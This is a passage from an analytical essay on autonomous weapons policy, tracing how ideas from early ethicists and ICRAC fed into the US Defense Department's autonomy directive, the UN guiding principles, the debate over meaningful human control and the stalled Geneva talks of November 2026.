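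The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor promises to keep a human in the loop, though people often describe it in those terms. Three senior officials must approve weapons outside certain exempt categories before formal development and again before the services field them. In an urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive most of these requirements, but not the legal review. All the weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive doesn't define "appropriate". In *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, ICRAC found the policy more complicated than the "stony rejection" of a ban it appeared to be at first glance.

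Several of the directive's rules deal with problems raised in the founding texts. Sparrow expected enemy jamming to push armies towards autonomy. The directive bars a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle from picking new targets for itself if it loses contact with its operator. This is the sensible answer to jamming, but a military service that dislikes the rule can still ask for approval to build an autonomous weapon instead.

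Lin and colleagues wanted rigorous tests, and the directive requires testing "against adaptive adversaries". After any change to the software, testers must check that the safety features still work. A weapon that kept learning in service would have trouble meeting this rule, since its behaviour would change with no one there to test it.

The directive's exemption for supervised weapons such as the Phalanx doesn't extend to selecting humans as targets. This is very close to Canning's proposal that machines should target machines. Canning worked for the Navy and had discussed his idea with Pentagon lawyers, so a connection is quite possible. But all eight documents in the directive's reference list come from the Pentagon. Officials who had to keep the Phalanx legal and wanted to be careful about killing people could have reached the same rule without reading Canning or anyone else.

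### The current directive

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the 2012 text on 25 January 2023. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the definition now refers to an "operator" rather than a "human operator". The change matters little because an operator is still a person.

Other changes matter more. A weapon must now keep its attacks within a geographic area, as well as a period of time, that fit the commander's intentions. Sharkey had made a similar point when he contrasted the BLU-108's small reach with a mobile robot's. The department also requires technology that its staff can audit and explain. It applies its 2020 AI principles too, under which personnel remain responsible for what the systems do.

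The list of exemptions from senior review has grown. In 2012 a supervised weapon was exempt if it defended places or vehicles with people in them. Since 2023 it is also exempt if it defends remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, provided it targets only objects. ICRAC had already rejected, in Berlin, the idea that robots may use force on their own to protect themselves. The new exemption is also hard to reconcile with Arkin's case for robots, which depended on their being expendable.

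On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered a further revision within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS wants the new version to treat the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system, which would address Coeckelbergh's complaint about the focus on single machines. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary, worried that a rushed update might reduce testing or limit commanders' ability to use their judgment (Gallego, 2026). It is unclear whether the department met the 3 September deadline, and the 2023 text seems to be the latest one in public.

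### From the responsibility gap to a UN principle

In November 2013 the 117 states in the Convention on Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons, agreed to discuss autonomous weapons. Campaigners liked this forum because the treaty had banned blinding lasers before any army used them. But the members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal.

Eighty-seven countries took part in the first meeting, in Geneva in May 2014. Three of the founding authors addressed the diplomats in person. Sharkey debated Arkin, and Asaro spoke on the morality of the decision to kill. In 2017 the talks moved to a formal group of governmental experts, and in 2019 the member states endorsed eleven guiding principles.

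One of these principles is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Sparrow would agree that a machine cannot be held accountable, but he argued that once a weapon is autonomous enough, no human can fairly be held responsible either. The principle simply states that a human is responsible. This is closer to the position of Lin and colleagues, who held the commander responsible, or to the "blank check" of Champagne and Tonkens. The principle is useful in diplomacy because it stops a government from blaming its software, but it doesn't specify whom a court should convict.

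Campaigners continued to argue that there was a responsibility gap. In *Mind the Gap* (2015), Human Rights Watch argued that almost everyone involved would escape liability under existing law. A commander is guilty of failing to prevent a subordinate's crime only if there was a crime, and on this view a robot can't commit one because it has no criminal intent. Sparrow hadn't raised this legal difficulty. States could fix it by creating a new offence, such as recklessly deploying a weapon, which would also fit the view that whoever decides to take the risk should bear the blame.

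*Losing Humanity* documents Sparrow's influence on the campaign, but his influence on the UN principle is harder to establish. His argument had been circulating for twelve years when the principle was adopted, through campaigners and the UN's own experts. But military lawyers have always held commanders responsible for weapons, and could have arrived at the principle without him.

### Discrimination as a legal test

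Sharkey's doubts about sensors became the legal question of whether a weapon is unlawful if it can't tell civilians from fighters. Human Rights Watch thought that fully autonomous weapons would probably fail this test. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at the US Naval War College, replied in 2013 that it had confused whether a weapon is unlawful in itself with whether a particular use of it is unlawful. He argued that a weapon is unlawful in itself only if nobody can aim it at a military target. A robot that can't recognise civilians might still be lawful to use against tanks in a desert or ships far out at sea, but unlawful to use in a town. Krishnan had said much the same in 2009.

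Schmitt seems right about the law, and his reply moved the argument from the weapon to the setting in which it is used. In 2021 the Red Cross recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the situation, especially to keep the weapons away from civilians. The kill boxes proposed by Lin and colleagues relied on similar limits, but their proposal would have allowed robots to attack people inside the boxes.

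### A standard that became a benefit

The better-than-human standard survived mostly in American papers. In a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks, the United States described the "humanitarian benefits" of new weapons technology. It said autonomous functions could let a bomb disarm itself if it missed, show commanders where civilians were, improve estimates of an attack's effects and aim weapons more accurately. Robots could also reduce the need to shoot quickly in self-defence.

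The last item is Arkin's argument about the soldier at the checkpoint. The US Army had paid for his research, so it is plausible that the argument in the paper came from him, but the funding doesn't prove it.

The 2018 paper replaces the original standard, a test that a robot could fail, with a list of possible benefits as reasons not to restrict the technology. Several of these benefits don't require a machine to choose its targets. For example, a map that shows where civilians are helps a human pilot just as much.

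The guiding principles of 2019 include a mild version of this argument, that states should consider how the technology could help them comply with the laws of war. States presumably all accepted this because it doesn't commit them to anything.

### Meaningful human control

ICRAC's basic demand was that machines should not decide to kill people. In diplomacy this became a demand for "meaningful human control", a phrase that Article 36 introduced into the debate in 2013 and ICRAC adopted the same year. According to Sharkey, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain were among the countries stressing such control in 2014, while the United States preferred to speak of "appropriate" human involvement.

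ICRAC supplied the principle and some of its advocates, and another organisation supplied the phrase "meaningful human control". The phrase was an improvement on "human in the loop" because "meaningful" at least leads readers to ask what the person knew.

That question has been harder to answer. In 2016 the philosopher Heather Roff, who had been an ICRAC member, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 listed some requirements: predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user, time to intervene, and somebody accountable. The list is reasonable, but it sets no minimum time or maximum error rate, so it wouldn't settle whether Sparrow's pilot, with four seconds and a moving icon, was in control.

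By 2025 the experts' draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The wording combines the American terms "appropriate" and "judgement" with the campaigners' term "control", so each side could probably interpret it as supporting its own position.

### What fell away and what grew

Neither the directive nor the guiding principles mentions Asimov's laws, punishing robots or giving them rights. These subjects probably disappeared because officials had no decision to make about them. One of the guiding principles warns against describing the technology in human terms. Sharkey had made the same complaint about words borrowed from psychology, but there is no evidence that the diplomats got the idea from him.

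ICRAC's programme became narrower too. Its 2009 mission statement listed five subjects for discussion. When Sharkey quoted it in 2014 to announce that its first part had succeeded, the quotation included only the threshold of conflict and the prohibition of autonomous weapons, and omitted the limits on remotely operated weapons, nuclear weapons and robots in space. A campaign with one demand is easier to explain, and other forums dealt with space weapons. But the limits on remotely operated drones were meant to reduce the benefit of cheating on a ban, and the later campaign gave up that protection.

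Lin and colleagues had dismissed dignity in a few lines, but by 2025 it was at the centre of ICRAC's case. At the UN General Assembly's informal consultations in New York that May, Asaro (2025) argued in *Statement on Ethical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee* that accuracy could never be enough. He said proportionality involves weighing values that have no natural numerical measure, so any life an algorithm decides to take is "by definition, taken arbitrarily".

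He also accepted more autonomy than he had in 2012, when he wanted human judgment in every case. The statement would allow autonomous weapons to attack things that are military by nature, such as tanks and bases, under human supervision and regulatory limits. They could not attack people directly, or civilian objects such as a bridge that an army is using.

This position is more practical and again close to Canning's, but it is harder to defend on grounds of dignity. Asaro says that aiming at a tank means accepting that the crew may die, while aiming at a soldier makes killing the goal. But an army that shoots an infantryman usually wants to stop him fighting, just as it does with the tank, so it isn't clear why the crew's deaths should need less thought. The distinction may be better defended as a way to avoid mistakes, since tanks are easier to recognise and civilians don't drive them.

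In ICRAC's other statement that day, the political scientist Matthew Bolton discussed people who survive attacks by autonomous weapons. For almost three decades, weapons treaties had included duties to help victims and clean up contaminated land, but the talks on autonomous weapons had neglected both. Bolton asked who would deal with the pollution if an autonomous weapon sank a ship, and how injured civilians would get medical care. The founding texts discussed compensation mainly as a question of who was liable, but a treaty could require states to help victims before liability is settled.

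### November 2026

In November 2026, governments at the UN talks in Geneva agreed to keep talking but made no firm commitment to restrict the weapons. The Associated Press described the effort to set rules as having "run aground" (*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, ABC News, 2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that the talks ended without a mandate for a treaty after Russia blocked formal negotiations, and that 128 countries would keep talking until 2028. Russia could do this because the convention's members decide by consensus.

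In 2013 Roff hoped to ban the technology "before it actually harms innocent civilians". The talks are now due to last until 2028. The political advantage of an early ban shrinks as governments buy the weapons.
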